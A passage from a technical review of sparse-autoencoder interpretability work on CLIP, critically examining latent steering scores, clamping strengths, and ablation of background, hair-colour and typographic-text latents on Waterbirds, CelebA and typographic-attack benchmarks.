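Suppose the probability is spread thinly over many words before clamping. If clamping moves all of it to one word, the score is about 1. If clamping spreads it evenly over n words, the score is n × (1/n)² = 1/n, so two words give 0.5 and ten give 0.1. Joseph and colleagues call a latent steerable if its score exceeds 0.10. A latent can pass by concentrating probability on fewer than ten words, or by giving one word about a third of it and scattering the rest.

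A high score therefore means that the effect is concentrated, but not that the favoured words are related in meaning. In one example, a "tree" latent and an "apache" latent had similar scores. The first moved probability to tree words, and the second spread it over words related to helicopters, such as "aircraft" and "rescue". Joseph and colleagues note that a latent promoting "carrot" and "organization" equally would score as high as one promoting two synonyms.

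They propose a second measure, the probability-weighted average distance of the promoted words from the vocabulary mean. They justify it for a vocabulary spread evenly over a sphere, where the mean is close to zero. There, every word is about 1 from the mean, so every latent would get nearly the same value. Measuring the distances between the promoted words would address the problem more directly.

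Two other properties of the score matter for spurious features:

- It depends on the word list. A water latent that spreads probability evenly over "lake", "ocean", "river", "pond" and eight similar words scores about 0.08 and fails, although its meaning is clear and it might well shift the choice between waterbird and landbird.
- Lost probability counts as well as gained probability. If CLIP gave "dog" a probability of 0.4 and clamping scattered it over hundreds of words, the loss alone would contribute 0.16, enough to pass without promoting any concept.

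### The counts at the last layer

Joseph and colleagues made their main count with a vanilla dictionary for layer 11, the last of the encoder's twelve layers (numbered from 0). To save computation, they tested 12,000 of the 49,152 latents, clamping each at 150, and 1,322 (11%) passed the threshold. About 100 were "perfectly" steerable, meaning that the clamp moved all the probability to a single word, as with a latent for dragons. In CLIP's deeper layers generally, 10–15% of latents were steerable.

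They also clamped the encoder's own neurons. In a sample of a quarter of the latents and a quarter of the neurons at layer 11, the latents reached about 550 words of the vocabulary (11%) and the neurons about 50 (1%). The dictionary reaches more words mainly because it offers 64 times as many directions to try. The 192 sampled neurons reached about one word for every four tried, and the latents about one for every 22. Individual neurons could also be as steerable as individual latents, and the steerable share was similar for both.

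The coverage figure is also harder to interpret than the count of steerable latents. Joseph and colleagues define coverage as the number of latents above a stricter threshold, but report it as a number of words. It isn't clear whether two latents that both promote "dragon" count once or twice.

### Why many latents do nothing

When Joseph and colleagues clamped the latents, some had little or no effect, and others spread probability over hundreds or thousands of words. They offer three possible reasons.

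The first is that these latents don't meaningfully affect CLIP's output. At the last layer, this would be true if a latent's decoder direction lay mostly in the components that the projection W discards.

Experiments on language models provide more direct evidence for this explanation. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish latents that track patterns in the input from latents that promote particular words in the output. They sampled 100 latents from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, clamped each one on a neutral prompt and measured how much the probability of its associated words rose. Few latents scored high on both the input and the output measure. Those in the first half of the layers mostly tracked the input, and those in the last third mostly affected the output. About 60% of the latents fell below a low threshold for output effects. One latent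 that was active on the word "primary" did nothing useful when amplified, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school". CLIP may have similar latents, which detect something in the image without shifting the prediction in a recognisable direction.

The second is that some latents affect the output only in combination with others. At the last layer, the latents' contributions add up before normalisation, so they can combine only in the sense that the sum of several directions points towards a word that none of them points towards alone. Latents in earlier layers can be combined in more complicated ways by the layers that follow.

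The third is that the vocabulary lacks the right word. Joseph and colleagues show a latent whose effect never concentrated on one word, however strong the clamp. The ten words it promoted most included "sand", "desert", "beach", "ground" and "floor". They judge the latent coherent and think the vocabulary is missing its true concept. A larger vocabulary might reduce the problem, although adding near-synonyms can also lower a latent's score. A study of background reliance needs to find latents like this one, for a type of ground, so the steerable set could easily leave out relevant latents.

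### Clear names and steerable latents

A second count on CLIP compares how well clamping a latent steers the output with how well the latent's name fits. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents on a larger CLIP model and measured how clamping changed the answers of LLaVA, a chat model that receives its pictures through CLIP's image encoder. Adapting the set-up of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), they gave LLaVA a blank white picture, held one latent at 50, and asked for a one-word description. The steering score was the similarity between LLaVA's word and the latent's automatically assigned name. Clamping a latent named "lake" made LLaVA answer "lake", but clamping one named "toiletries" made it answer "strawberry".

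They then split the latents at the average of each score:

| | Steers better than average | Steers worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| Name fits better than average | 18.84% | 19.87% |
| Name fits worse than average | 25.03% | 36.26% |

Of the latents with well-fitting names, 49% steered better than average, compared with 41% of the others. A well-fitting name is therefore only weak evidence that a latent can move the output. These percentages can't be compared directly with the 11% above because the split at the average is arbitrary. The steering score also depends on the name, so a latent with a strong effect but a wrong name gets a low score.

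### How far 150 is from an ordinary picture

Joseph and colleagues chose 150 because larger values changed nothing further. The ceiling probably comes from the normalisation before the projection. Every decoder direction has length 1. If the rest of the activation has length r and is at right angles to the latent's direction, the cosine similarity between the clamped activation and that direction is

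s / √(s² + r²)

If r were 15, a made-up value, a clamp of 3 would give a similarity of 0.20, a clamp of 15 would give 0.71, and a clamp of 150 would give 0.995. At 150, almost nothing of the picture is left, and CLIP will give nearly the same answer whatever the photograph shows. The score at the ceiling therefore mostly measures how closely the latent's fixed direction points to particular words, which an experimenter could compute from the dictionary and the text encoder without any pictures. Whether the experimenter keeps the reconstruction error also hardly matters at this strength, because the clamp outweighs it.

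It isn't clear how strongly these latents activate on real photographs, but 150 may be far above their usual level. In their removal experiments, Joseph and colleagues selected latents by how much higher their average activation was on pictures with the spurious feature than on pictures without it. The largest threshold they tried for this difference was 1. A latent's peak activation will be higher than its average, which includes many pictures on which the latent is off, but the peak probably doesn't reach 150.

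The count of 1,322 therefore shows that about a ninth of the sampled directions push CLIP towards a small set of words when they dominate the activation. It isn't evidence that ordinary predictions depend on those directions, because the experimenter supplies the activation, and even a latent that is never active on a real picture can pass the test.

The denominator is also wrong for a question about spurious features, because the 12,000 latents include those for objects, textures, colours and anything else that helps to reconstruct the activation. If 1% of them responded to backgrounds, the count of 1,322 steerable latents would be possible whether all 120 of those were steerable or none were. A study of spurious features would first select the latents for the feature in question, then clamp each one at an activation that real pictures reach and measure how far this shifts the margin between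 the classes that the feature might lead CLIP to confuse. For a water latent, it would measure the margin between waterbird and landbird rather than the probabilities of 5,000 words.

### What counts as equal strength

A clamping strength can be set as a multiple of the latent's highest natural activation. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) did this in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet while keeping the reconstruction error. Interesting results usually required values outside the range observed in the SAE's training data, but 100 times the maximum typically made the model produce nonsense, such as one word repeated forever. If CLIP is similar, a count restricted to natural activations would be well below 11%.

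Stronger clamps also have more side effects. *ScopeSAE* (2026) found this for every SAE method it tested in language models. For its own method, which degraded least, doubling the strength from 10 to 20 raised perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is) from about 1.4 to 2.3 times the normal level, and the model's top choice of next word stayed the same less than 62% of the time. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a chat model built on a version of CLIP trained to have sparse outputs. Stronger steering was more effective, but high strengths were increasingly likely to corrupt the output.

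How two interventions compare also depends on what the experimenter holds equal. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma and Llama language models in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*. They kept the dictionary and the group of latents fixed, and computed the latents' activations both with the SAE's own encoder and with a separate fit to the same model activation. They then took the difference in the group's activations between two sentences, one needing "is" and one needing "are", and added it to the model's activation on the first sentence. They counted a transfer if the model switched to the second sentence's verb.

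To compare the two versions fairly, they rescaled the refitted version to match the encoder's version in two ways. One made the two changes equally long, and the other made them shift the model's next-word probabilities by the same overall amount. On 304 new inputs for Llama, the encoder's version produced 175 transfers. With equal length, the refitted version lost 11 of these and gained one on another input. With an equal overall change in probabilities, the two versions matched on every decision. The average difference in their effects on the model's raw scores was 0.181 with equal length and 0.021 with an equal change in probabilities.

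Neither rule was always best. On 24 inputs testing whether the model chose "himself" or "herself", matching the length separately at each word gave the closest agreement, with an average difference of 0.012, compared with 0.047 for matching the overall change in probabilities. The rule based on probabilities also has a built-in advantage, because it uses the model's output on the input being tested. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat it as a diagnostic. They also don't assume that the encoder's version is the correct one.

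Eleven lost transfers out of 175 is a modest effect, and the experiment used templated sentences, not pictures. But it shows that two experimenters who change the same latents can reach different conclusions about individual cases because they define equal strength differently. Joseph and colleagues in one sense avoided this problem by clamping at the ceiling, where extra strength no longer matters, but that setting is the furthest from ordinary use. For CLIP, it would be more informative to report the strength at which each latent first passes the threshold, alongside the highest activation it reaches on real photographs. Comparing latents with neurons would require both measurements for each.

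### Steering at about twice the natural activation

Chatzoudis and colleagues changed the latents much less. Their additive method, VS2 (Visual Sparse Steering), multiplies an image's active latents by γ and adds the resulting change in the reconstruction, scaled by λ, to the original activation. The total amplification is α = λ(γ − 1). CIFAR-100 accuracy was highest at λ = 2.1 and γ = 1.5, which gives α = 1.05, so each active latent ends up at about twice its natural activation.

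At this strength, steering improved zero-shot accuracy in all six main tests. The gains were largest on CIFAR-100, at 3.45 and 4.12 points for the two CLIP models, and stayed below 2 points on bird species and Tiny-ImageNet. Accuracy fell when either setting became too large. Steering more layers also lowered accuracy. For the larger model on CIFAR-100, steering only the last layer gave 68.08%, but steering the last three gave 59.36%, below unsteered CLIP's 63.96%. So active latents can change predictions, and sometimes improve accuracy, at strengths not far from natural ones.

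These gains don't show which latents matter. Chatzoudis and colleagues prove that, apart from the reconstruction error, their method moves each activation away from the dictionary's constant vector b, which is close to the average activation. Leaving normalisation aside, the steered score of class c is then

(1 + α)(Wx · t_c) − α(Wb · t_c)

The first term raises all the scores in proportion and can't change their order. The second subtracts part of the score that class c gets from an average picture. VS2 therefore mostly works by correcting CLIP's bias towards some classes regardless of the picture, and moving activations away from their average without an SAE might achieve much the same. This may be why accuracy improved most for classes that CLIP confuses with a similar one, such as tractors mislabelled as lawn mowers, where it rose from 55% to 80%. VS2 amplifies background latents by the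 same factor as object latents, so higher accuracy isn't evidence that CLIP relies less on the background.

A second version, VS2++, finds the 50 training pictures most similar to the test picture. It strengthens the latents typical of the neighbours that share a class and weakens those typical of the rest. With the neighbours' true labels, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 61.07% to 81.95% for the smaller model. Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that the latents that matter for reconstructing an activation need not be the ones that matter for classification. This is plausible, but most of the gain seems to come from the neighbours' labels and not from the dictionary. Steering with the same neighbours and no SAE gave 81.85% on CIFAR-100, and on Tiny-ImageNet it did better than VS2++, with 80.38% against 73.27%.

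## Removing background and hair-colour latents on Waterbirds and CelebA

Joseph and colleagues tested whether CLIP's ordinary predictions depend on spurious features by removing latents instead of clamping them. They used Waterbirds and CelebA, with dictionaries for the same CLIP ViT-B/32 model. Removing the selected latents raised worst-group accuracy by 3.3 points on CelebA and 2.2 on Waterbirds. The gains were larger when they accepted some loss of accuracy on the other groups.

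### The datasets and the size of their groups

The four Waterbirds groups are waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on water and landbirds on land. CelebA contains celebrity photographs labelled for gender, hair colour and many other attributes. Joseph and colleagues asked CLIP for the person's gender and treated blond hair as the spurious feature, so their groups are blond men, non-blond men, blond women and non-blond women. Most studies instead ask for hair colour and treat gender as the spurious feature. The groups are the same, but the errors differ. CLIP might call a blond man a woman in the first version and call his hair dark in the second, so results from the two are not directly comparable.

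Joseph and colleagues don't give the group sizes, but readers can work them out from the accuracies in the appendix. On CelebA, every worst-group accuracy corresponds to a whole number of pictures out of 180, and every overall accuracy to a whole number out of 720, which fits a test set with 180 pictures in each group. On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracies fit a group of 642 pictures, presumably waterbirds on land, and the overall accuracies fit a test set of 5,794.

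On these numbers, the intact model makes 52 errors on CelebA, 40 of them in one group. On Waterbirds, it correctly classifies 144 of the 642 pictures in the worst group.

### How the experiment selects latents

The selection starts from the training pictures, which the researchers split into those with the spurious feature (blond hair, or a water background) and those without it. At each layer, they select every latent j for which

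mean activation with the feature > mean activation without it + τ

They tried thresholds τ from 0.000001 to 1. For each threshold, they set the selected latents to zero, one layer at a time, and measured CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on validation data. They kept two sets of latents per layer. The strict set maximised both overall and worst-group accuracy. The relaxed set favoured the worst group and could lower the other groups' accuracy by up to 4%. They evaluated both sets on held-out test images.

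The rule can also select latents for the class itself, because the spurious feature and the class often occur together in the training pictures. Most Waterbirds training pictures with water also show a waterbird, so a latent for webbed feet or a gull's outline would be more active on the water pictures and could pass the threshold. Removing it would make waterbirds harder to recognise on any background. On CelebA, a latent for typically female features could pass as a blond-hair latent, since most blond people in the dataset are women. The validation step only limits the harm from removing such latents, whereas comparing pictures of the same class with and without the feature would avoid selecting them.

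Another limitation is that the rule selects latents for only one background. Joseph and colleagues define the feature on Waterbirds as a water background, so the rule would select water latents. But if the worst group is waterbirds on land, forest latents are probably the ones that mislead CLIP, and water latents are mostly off in those pictures. The paper's example images show both land and water backgrounds, so Joseph and colleagues may have run the selection for both.

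### Results under the two conditions

The table gives the best worst-group accuracy over all layers and dictionaries, and the number of correctly classified pictures each percentage implies. For random latents, it gives the full range.

| Condition | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 77.78% (140 of 180) | 22.43% (144 of 642) |
| Strict set | 81.11% (146), layers 7 and 8 | 24.61% (158), layer 2 |
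| Relaxed set | 86.67% (156), layer 9 | 36.60% (235), layer 5 |
| Neurons, strict | 78.89% (142), layer 0 | 22.43% (144), all layers |
| Neurons, relaxed | 80.56% (145), layer 1 | 22.43% (144), all layers |
| Random latents, strict | 77.78% (140) | 22.27–22.43% (143–144) |
| Random latents, relaxed | 77.22–78.89% (139–142) | 22.12–22.59% (142–145) |

The strict gains amount to 6 pictures on CelebA and 14 on Waterbirds. With 180 pictures, an accuracy near 78% has a standard error of about 3 points, roughly the size of the CelebA gain. Both accuracies come from the same pictures, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than that suggests. The strength of the evidence depends on how many pictures changed in each direction, which Joseph and colleagues don't report. If six CelebA pictures became right and none became wrong, a split that lopsided would happen by chance about once in 32 times.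 If eight became right and two became wrong, it would happen about once in nine.

For CelebA, the pattern across dictionaries is better evidence than the best result alone. Joseph and colleagues tested five dictionaries, which gave 58 strict results across the layers. Worst-group accuracy rose in 40 of them, stayed the same in 18 and never fell. At layer 7, each of the five dictionaries corrected a net five or six pictures. The results all use the same 180 pictures, so they aren't independent, but they make a chance effect unlikely. CLIP's gender predictions therefore probably depend a little on latents that respond to blond hair.

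The strict Waterbirds result is much weaker. Of 36 results from three dictionaries, five were better than the intact model, 29 were the same and two were worse. One of the two worse results, at layer 0, classified 14 fewer worst-group pictures correctly, which matches the size of the best result's gain. Its latents had done well on the validation pictures, so a gain or loss of 14 pictures could come from the choice of threshold.

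At six of the twelve layers, no dictionary changed either accuracy under the strict condition. The search probably found no threshold that improved both measures on the validation images, and so selected few or no latents. The unchanged accuracies therefore don't show that CLIP ignores the background at those layers. The relaxed sets at layers 6 and 7 raised worst-group accuracy to 33.18% and 28.66%.

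For the vanilla dictionary, removing the relaxed sets gave higher overall and worst-group accuracy than removing the strict ones at layers 4 to 8, even though the relaxed condition permits some damage. At layer 5 on Waterbirds, removing the relaxed set corrected a net 91 pictures in the worst group and 73 overall, so the other three groups together lost 18 of their 5,152. The best relaxed result on CelebA corrected 16 pictures in the worst group and lost two elsewhere. These counts assume that the same group was worst before and after the removal. They are also net, so larger gains and losses among the other groups may cancel out. Without each group's accuracy, it isn't clear whether removing the relaxed sets makes CLIP rely less on the background or answer "waterbird" more often.

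### What the controls establish

The random ablations changed worst-group accuracy by at most two pictures, so the relaxed gains of 16 and 91 pictures can't come from the damage that ablation does in general. The control is still weak, because Joseph and colleagues don't say that they matched the random latents to the selected ones by activation.

Random ablation may have been a more demanding control in one exceptional case, a top-k dictionary at layer 2. There it lowered overall accuracy on Waterbirds from 68.81% to 64.20%, or 267 fewer pictures classified correctly. The selected set was probably so large that a random set of the same size included many active latents. Removing the selected latents instead raised overall accuracy to 71.95% but lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.65%. This would be expected if the selected set included latents for waterbirds themselves. CLIP would then answer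 "landbird" more often, which would raise overall accuracy if landbirds are the larger class but lower accuracy for waterbirds on land.

The comparison with the neuron control favours the dictionary, but it isn't quite fair. Zeroing neurons changed no Waterbirds figure under either condition, perhaps because no set of neurons met the criterion on the validation pictures, in which case the experiment removed nothing. Replacing each neuron's activation with its mean would have been a fairer test than zeroing it. On CelebA, zeroing neurons helped under the relaxed condition by up to five pictures, compared with 16 for the latents.

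Joseph and colleagues don't say whether they kept the reconstruction error, but the random control makes it very likely that they did. Of the 36 strict random results on Waterbirds, 34 match the intact model to two decimals in both overall and worst-group accuracy. The top-k dictionaries with 64 active latents explain only 68% to 83% of the variance at the layers with reported figures. Using such a reconstruction without the error would almost certainly have changed how many of the 5,794 pictures the model classified correctly. The measured gains therefore come from removing the latents, though any background information in the error stayed in the model.

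The researchers probably used the test results to choose the best dictionary for each layer. They write that they picked the top-performing one, and their summary of the strict Waterbirds results pairs an overall accuracy of 71.95% with a worst-group accuracy of 24.61% at layer 2. The first figure comes from the top-k dictionary, which lowered worst-group accuracy, and the second from the vanilla dictionary, which had an overall accuracy of 68.99%. The summary also combines results from different dictionaries at layer 0. Choosing the best of several noisy results overstates the gain, though the bias is small for CelebA because the dictionaries agree.

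### Removing concepts from the final image vector

In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the background at the very end of the image encoder, where no later layer can react to the change. They used a much smaller dictionary, which they built without training an SAE. They took the final vectors of a dataset's pictures, which have 512 numbers each in ViT-B/32, and found the 50 directions along which the vectors vary most. They then rotated these directions using Varimax, so that each picture has large coefficients on a few of them and small coefficients on the rest. This makes the directions easier to interpret, and they call each rotated direction a concept. Each picture's vector is approximately a weighted sum of the 50 concepts.

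To name the concepts, they wrote descriptions such as "a landbird with a forest background" for many combinations of bird and background, and ranked the descriptions by their similarity to each concept. If the top descriptions shared a background but named different birds, they treated the concept as spurious. They set its coefficient to zero, rebuilt the vector from the remaining concepts and classified the result zero-shot.

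They also measured accuracy after rebuilding the vector from all 50 concepts, which separates the effect of the removal from the effect of the approximation:

| Dataset | Measure | Intact | All 50 concepts | Spurious concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Average | 84.8% | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 38.1% | 39.0% | 60.7% |
| CelebA | Average | 81.2% | 78.1% | 82.6% |
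| CelebA | Worst group | 74.2% | 74.9% | 75.1% |
| iWildCam | Accuracy | 6.23% | 3.83% | 18.8% |

Zhao and colleagues report a 22.6-point gain for the worst Waterbirds group. Only 0.9 points of this come from the approximation, so almost all of it is due to removing the background concepts. Average accuracy also rose, which makes it less likely that the edit simply shifted CLIP's answers towards one class. This is good evidence that zero-shot CLIP uses the background on Waterbirds. A control that removes the same number of other concepts would make it stronger, but they don't report one. They list 4,795 Waterbirds images, the size of the training set, so it isn't clear which images they tested on or how many were in the worst group.

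On CelebA, where the task was hair colour and the spurious feature was eyeglasses, removing the eyeglasses concepts raised worst-group accuracy by only 0.2 points. One reason may be that CLIP's hair-colour predictions depend little on eyeglasses, in which case even successful removal would change little.

The iWildCam result is probably the least informative, though it looks the most impressive. The dataset contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, with 182 classes, and the spurious feature is the camera's location. Accuracy tripled from 6.23% to 18.8%, but average recall across classes only rose from 0.002 to 0.006. A classifier that gave the same answer to every picture would have an average recall of 1/182, or about 0.0055. The gain in accuracy could therefore come mostly from CLIP choosing one or a few common classes more often, in which case it is weak evidence about whether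 CLIP relies on the location.

### Projecting out SAE directions

DIAL (Disentangle, Identify, And Label-free removal) also edits the final vector, but uses an SAE. Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, designed it to need no labels. A user supplies the names of the spurious features, such as "male" and "female" for hair colour on CelebA, and CLIP itself sorts the pictures by these names. Each latent then gets an attribution score:

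(mean activation with the feature − mean activation without it) × cosine similarity of its decoder direction to the feature's text vector

DIAL takes the highest-scoring latents until they account for a chosen fraction α of the total score, then discards the ones least aligned with the rest. It finds the subspace spanned by the remaining decoder directions and subtracts a fraction λ of the part of the picture's vector that lies in it. It only edits pictures that CLIP has probably misclassified, which are those closer to another class's average vector than to their predicted class's, or whose nearest neighbours mostly have a different predicted class.

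| Dataset | CLIP model | Intact: average | Intact: worst group | DIAL: average | DIAL: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/32 | 68.48% | 41.37% | 71.88% | 52.82% |
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 83.72% | 31.93% | 82.60% | 68.69% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | ViT-B/32 | 84.27% | 78.89% | 85.54% | 83.47% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | ViT-L/14 | 81.20% | 73.35% | 86.87% | 85.24% |

The gain of nearly 37 points on Waterbirds with the larger model is far above anything in the layer-by-layer ablations, but much of it comes from choosing which pictures to edit. A variant, DIAL+, finds the spurious latents without being given their names. It reached 69.18% with this selection but only 51.56% when it edited every picture. For the smaller model, DIAL+ gained less than one point. Selecting pictures is a reasonable way to improve a classifier, but it weakens the causal test. When a binary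 classifier is wrong, any change to its answer makes it right, so almost any strong edit to pictures it has probably misclassified will correct some of them. Removing a random subspace of the same size from the same pictures would show how much of the gain depends on the background, but Yalavarthi and colleagues don't report such a control.

On CelebA, DIAL needed latents holding 30% of the total score and removed 50% to 60% of the subspace. On Waterbirds, it needed latents holding 65% to 75% of the score and removed 90% of the subspace. Backgrounds vary far more than hair does, so CLIP probably spreads "land" over many latents, and a short list of them would miss much of it.

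### How large the gap between groups is

The size of the gap between groups on Waterbirds doesn't fit the simplest explanation for a small gain, which is that CLIP hardly uses the feature. The accuracies above come from three set-ups for ViT-B/32, with different prompts and in some cases different weights. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 22% to 41% across them, and this 19-point range is nine times the strict gain.

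Later and larger models have the same problem. Yalavarthi and colleagues measured worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 37.85% for EVA02-E/14-plus, 51.09% for ViT-H/14 and 61.37% for a SigLIP model, though average accuracies were between 77% and 86%. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that in CLIP ViT-L/14, pictures of landbirds on water lie closer on average to the text "a photo of a waterbird" than pictures of waterbirds on land do. The paper's distance measure accounts for how widely each group is spread, so it differs from the similarity CLIP uses to classify images, but it is hard to explain why the landbirds would be closer unless the background matters a great deal.

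On hair colour, the gap is smaller but still substantial. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models. On the worst CelebA group, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 scored 75.8% and the strongest model they highlight scored 89.2%. They also used UrbanCars, which pastes cars and other objects onto city or country backgrounds, so that two spurious features can mislead the model at once. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 scored 29.6% on the worst UrbanCars group.

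In 26 comparisons where only model size changed, the larger model was on average 2.63 points better on ImageNet, but 0.56 points worse on the worst CelebA group and 4.22 points worse on the worst UrbanCars group. Training data mattered more than encoder size. A SigLIP2 model with the same encoder size and patch size as OpenAI's ViT-B/32 scored 86.7% on the worst CelebA group and 79.2% on the worst UrbanCars group. Changing the model raised accuracy on the worst CelebA group by about 11 points, compared with DIAL's gain of 4.6 on a similar test.

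### Why removing latents gained so little

The small gains from the strict set on Waterbirds must then have another cause. Selection was probably a large part of it, because the strict criterion excluded most of the relevant latents in the dictionary. The strict and relaxed sets came from the same dictionaries and layers, but the strict set corrected 14 of the 498 errors in the worst group at its best layer, and the relaxed set corrected 91.

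Comparing mean activations isn't necessarily the problem. Yalavarthi and colleagues tried this rule without the text similarity and got almost the same result on Waterbirds with the larger model, 68.85% against 68.69%. However, they applied it at the final vector, set the cutoff differently, and included both land and water.

Some of the background may also lie in the reconstruction error. The vanilla dictionary produced all five strict gains on Waterbirds. The top-k dictionaries, which allow far fewer active latents per patch, produced none, and their best result under the relaxed condition was 30.84%, compared with 36.60% for the vanilla dictionary. On CelebA, limiting the number of active latents made little difference at the best layers. This would be expected if a few latents are enough to capture blond hair but leave part of a varied background in the error, although the two kinds of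 dictionary were also trained differently.

Yalavarthi and colleagues found that projecting out the spurious subspace was much more effective than setting the same latents to zero. They suggest that projection also removes related directions that nobody has identified, which could be other latents or parts of the reconstruction error. With three dictionaries whose reconstruction losses were 0.44, 0.075 and 0.019, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 41.51%, 49.31% and 68.51% respectively, while on CelebA it stayed near 84.5%. But the dictionaries also seem to differ in architecture and training data, and the description of DIAL is inconsistent about whether it edits the original vector or the reconstruction. A poor dictionary could therefore have lowered accuracy on Waterbirds by missing the background or by discarding information about the birds.

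Another possibility is that later layers rebuild what the ablation removed. Joseph and colleagues ablated one layer at a time. If they remove the water latents at layer 2, the remaining layers can still recover the background from whatever the ablation missed. The larger gains at the final vector seem to support this, but the comparison isn't consistent. With ViT-B/32, DIAL gained 11.5 points on the worst Waterbirds group, less than the 14.2 points from the relaxed set at layer 5. (The baselines differ, and the second figure is the best of many.)

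The last layer provides a clearer test, because only the normalisation and the projection come after it. If rebuilding were the main obstacle, ablation should work best there, but ablating the relaxed set at layer 11 corrected only nine pictures in the worst Waterbirds group. One possible reason is that the dictionaries describe the class token poorly, since they learned from all 50 tokens, 49 of which are patches, and only the class token still affects the prediction at that point.

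Joseph and colleagues suggest that a diffuse feature such as a background is easier to remove early, before CLIP mixes it with other features, while a local one such as blond hair is easier to remove later. The best layers were 2 and 5 for Waterbirds and 7 to 9 for CelebA, which fits this explanation. Measuring the background latents at layer 11 after ablating those at layer 5 would test how much background information the layers in between restore.

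## Removing latents for written text under typographic attack

On Waterbirds, selecting background latents is difficult partly because most training pictures with water also show a waterbird. Written text avoids this problem because an experimenter can add a word to any picture and leave the rest unchanged. In a typographic attack, someone writes a misleading word on an object or image so that CLIP predicts that word. For example, CLIP can classify a picture of a cat as a goose when "Goose" is written across it.

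Comparing CLIP's predictions on the same picture with and without the written word shows how much the word affects them before any latents are removed. It also sets a target for the ablation. If removing the text latents removed all of the word's influence, accuracy would return almost to its clean level, falling short only because the word covers part of the picture. The Waterbirds experiments have no such target, so it is hard to say whether a two-point gain there is most of the possible improvement or very little of it.

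### Finding the text latents

Joseph and colleagues copied ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and added a word to every picture in the copy. They worked only at the last layer and selected latents by the same rule as on Waterbirds, but compared the copy with the original. Both sets contain the same objects, so a latent for fur has roughly the same mean activation in each and isn't selected.

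The rule favours latents that respond to writing in general over latents for particular words. If the added words are the 100 class names in equal numbers, a latent that responds only to the written word "tiger" is active on 1% of the attacked pictures. Its activation on those pictures would have to be about 100 to raise the mean by 1, the threshold the researchers chose.

A second step may bring some of these latents back. Joseph and colleagues added every latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with that of a latent already selected. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about ±0.04, so 0.2 is well above chance, but it is still a loose match (an angle of 78 degrees), and some of the added latents may have little to do with text. The final set contained 495 of the 49,152 latents (1%), though the researchers don't say how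 many came from each step. Removing the set lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points.

### Accuracy under attack

They tested the ablation on three sets of attacked images. RTA-100 has about 1,000, some real and some synthetic. PAINT has 110 photographs of everyday objects with misleading sticky notes, and a similar set by Materzyńska and colleagues has 171. They compared the ablation with Defense-Prefix, which Azuma and Matsui introduced in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023). Defense-Prefix trains one extra token and places it before the class name in the text prompt, leaving the image encoder unchanged.

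| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Text latents removed | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

With the latents removed, CLIP classifies about 60 more pictures correctly on RTA-100, 4 more on PAINT and 43 more on the third set. The PAINT gain is too small to rely on. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) calculated confidence intervals for a different defence on the same benchmarks. These extended 7 to 10 points either side of the measured gain on PAINT but only 2 to 3 points on RTA-100, so the 6-point gain from removing latents on RTA-100 is probably real.

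Joseph and colleagues claim state-of-the-art performance in their abstract, which their table only partly supports. Removing latents beat Defense-Prefix on PAINT by 0.01, or about one picture, and was behind it on the other two sets. Combining the two methods was clearly best on one set and tied with the better single method on the others. Joseph and colleagues are more careful in the results section, where they call their method "competitive" on the two sets where it was behind.

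The combined result also suggests that the ablation left some of the written word's influence in place. On the third set, adding the prefix raised accuracy from 0.79 to 0.88. The prefix was trained to make CLIP ignore writing and changes only the text vectors, so it should have helped little if the image vector no longer contained any information about the written word.

Joseph and colleagues don't report a random or neuron control for this task, so it is unclear whether they kept the reconstruction error. The 25-point gain is probably too large to come from general damage, but the two smaller gains would be more convincing with a control.

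### How much of the damage the ablation undoes

When clean accuracy is available, the share of the damage that a defence undoes is

(accuracy after the defence − attacked accuracy) / (clean accuracy − attacked accuracy)

The share of lost accuracy that removing the latents recovered can't be calculated for Joseph and colleagues' latents, because they report no accuracy for the same objects without the notes, and none for the attacked copy of ImageNet-100. The third set allows a rough upper bound. The combined defence reached 0.88 there, so clean accuracy is probably at least that high. If so, the attack lowered accuracy by at least 34 points, and removing the latents recovered 25 points, at most 74% of the loss.

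On synthetic attacks, Defense-Prefix undid about 35% of the damage to CLIP's accuracy. CLIP's average accuracy over ten datasets was 61.55% on the original pictures and 34.59% with words added. The prefix raised the second figure to 44.13% and lowered the first by about one point. On photographs of real attacks, it raised accuracy from 46.82% to 63.11%. The clean average can't be used to calculate how much of the damage this undid, because the photographs show different objects from the ten datasets.

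### Ablating the heads that read text

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) removed the influence of text without a dictionary. The researchers trained linear probes to identify the word added to an image from the class token at each layer. The probes did poorly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% accuracy at the last layer of every CLIP model tested.

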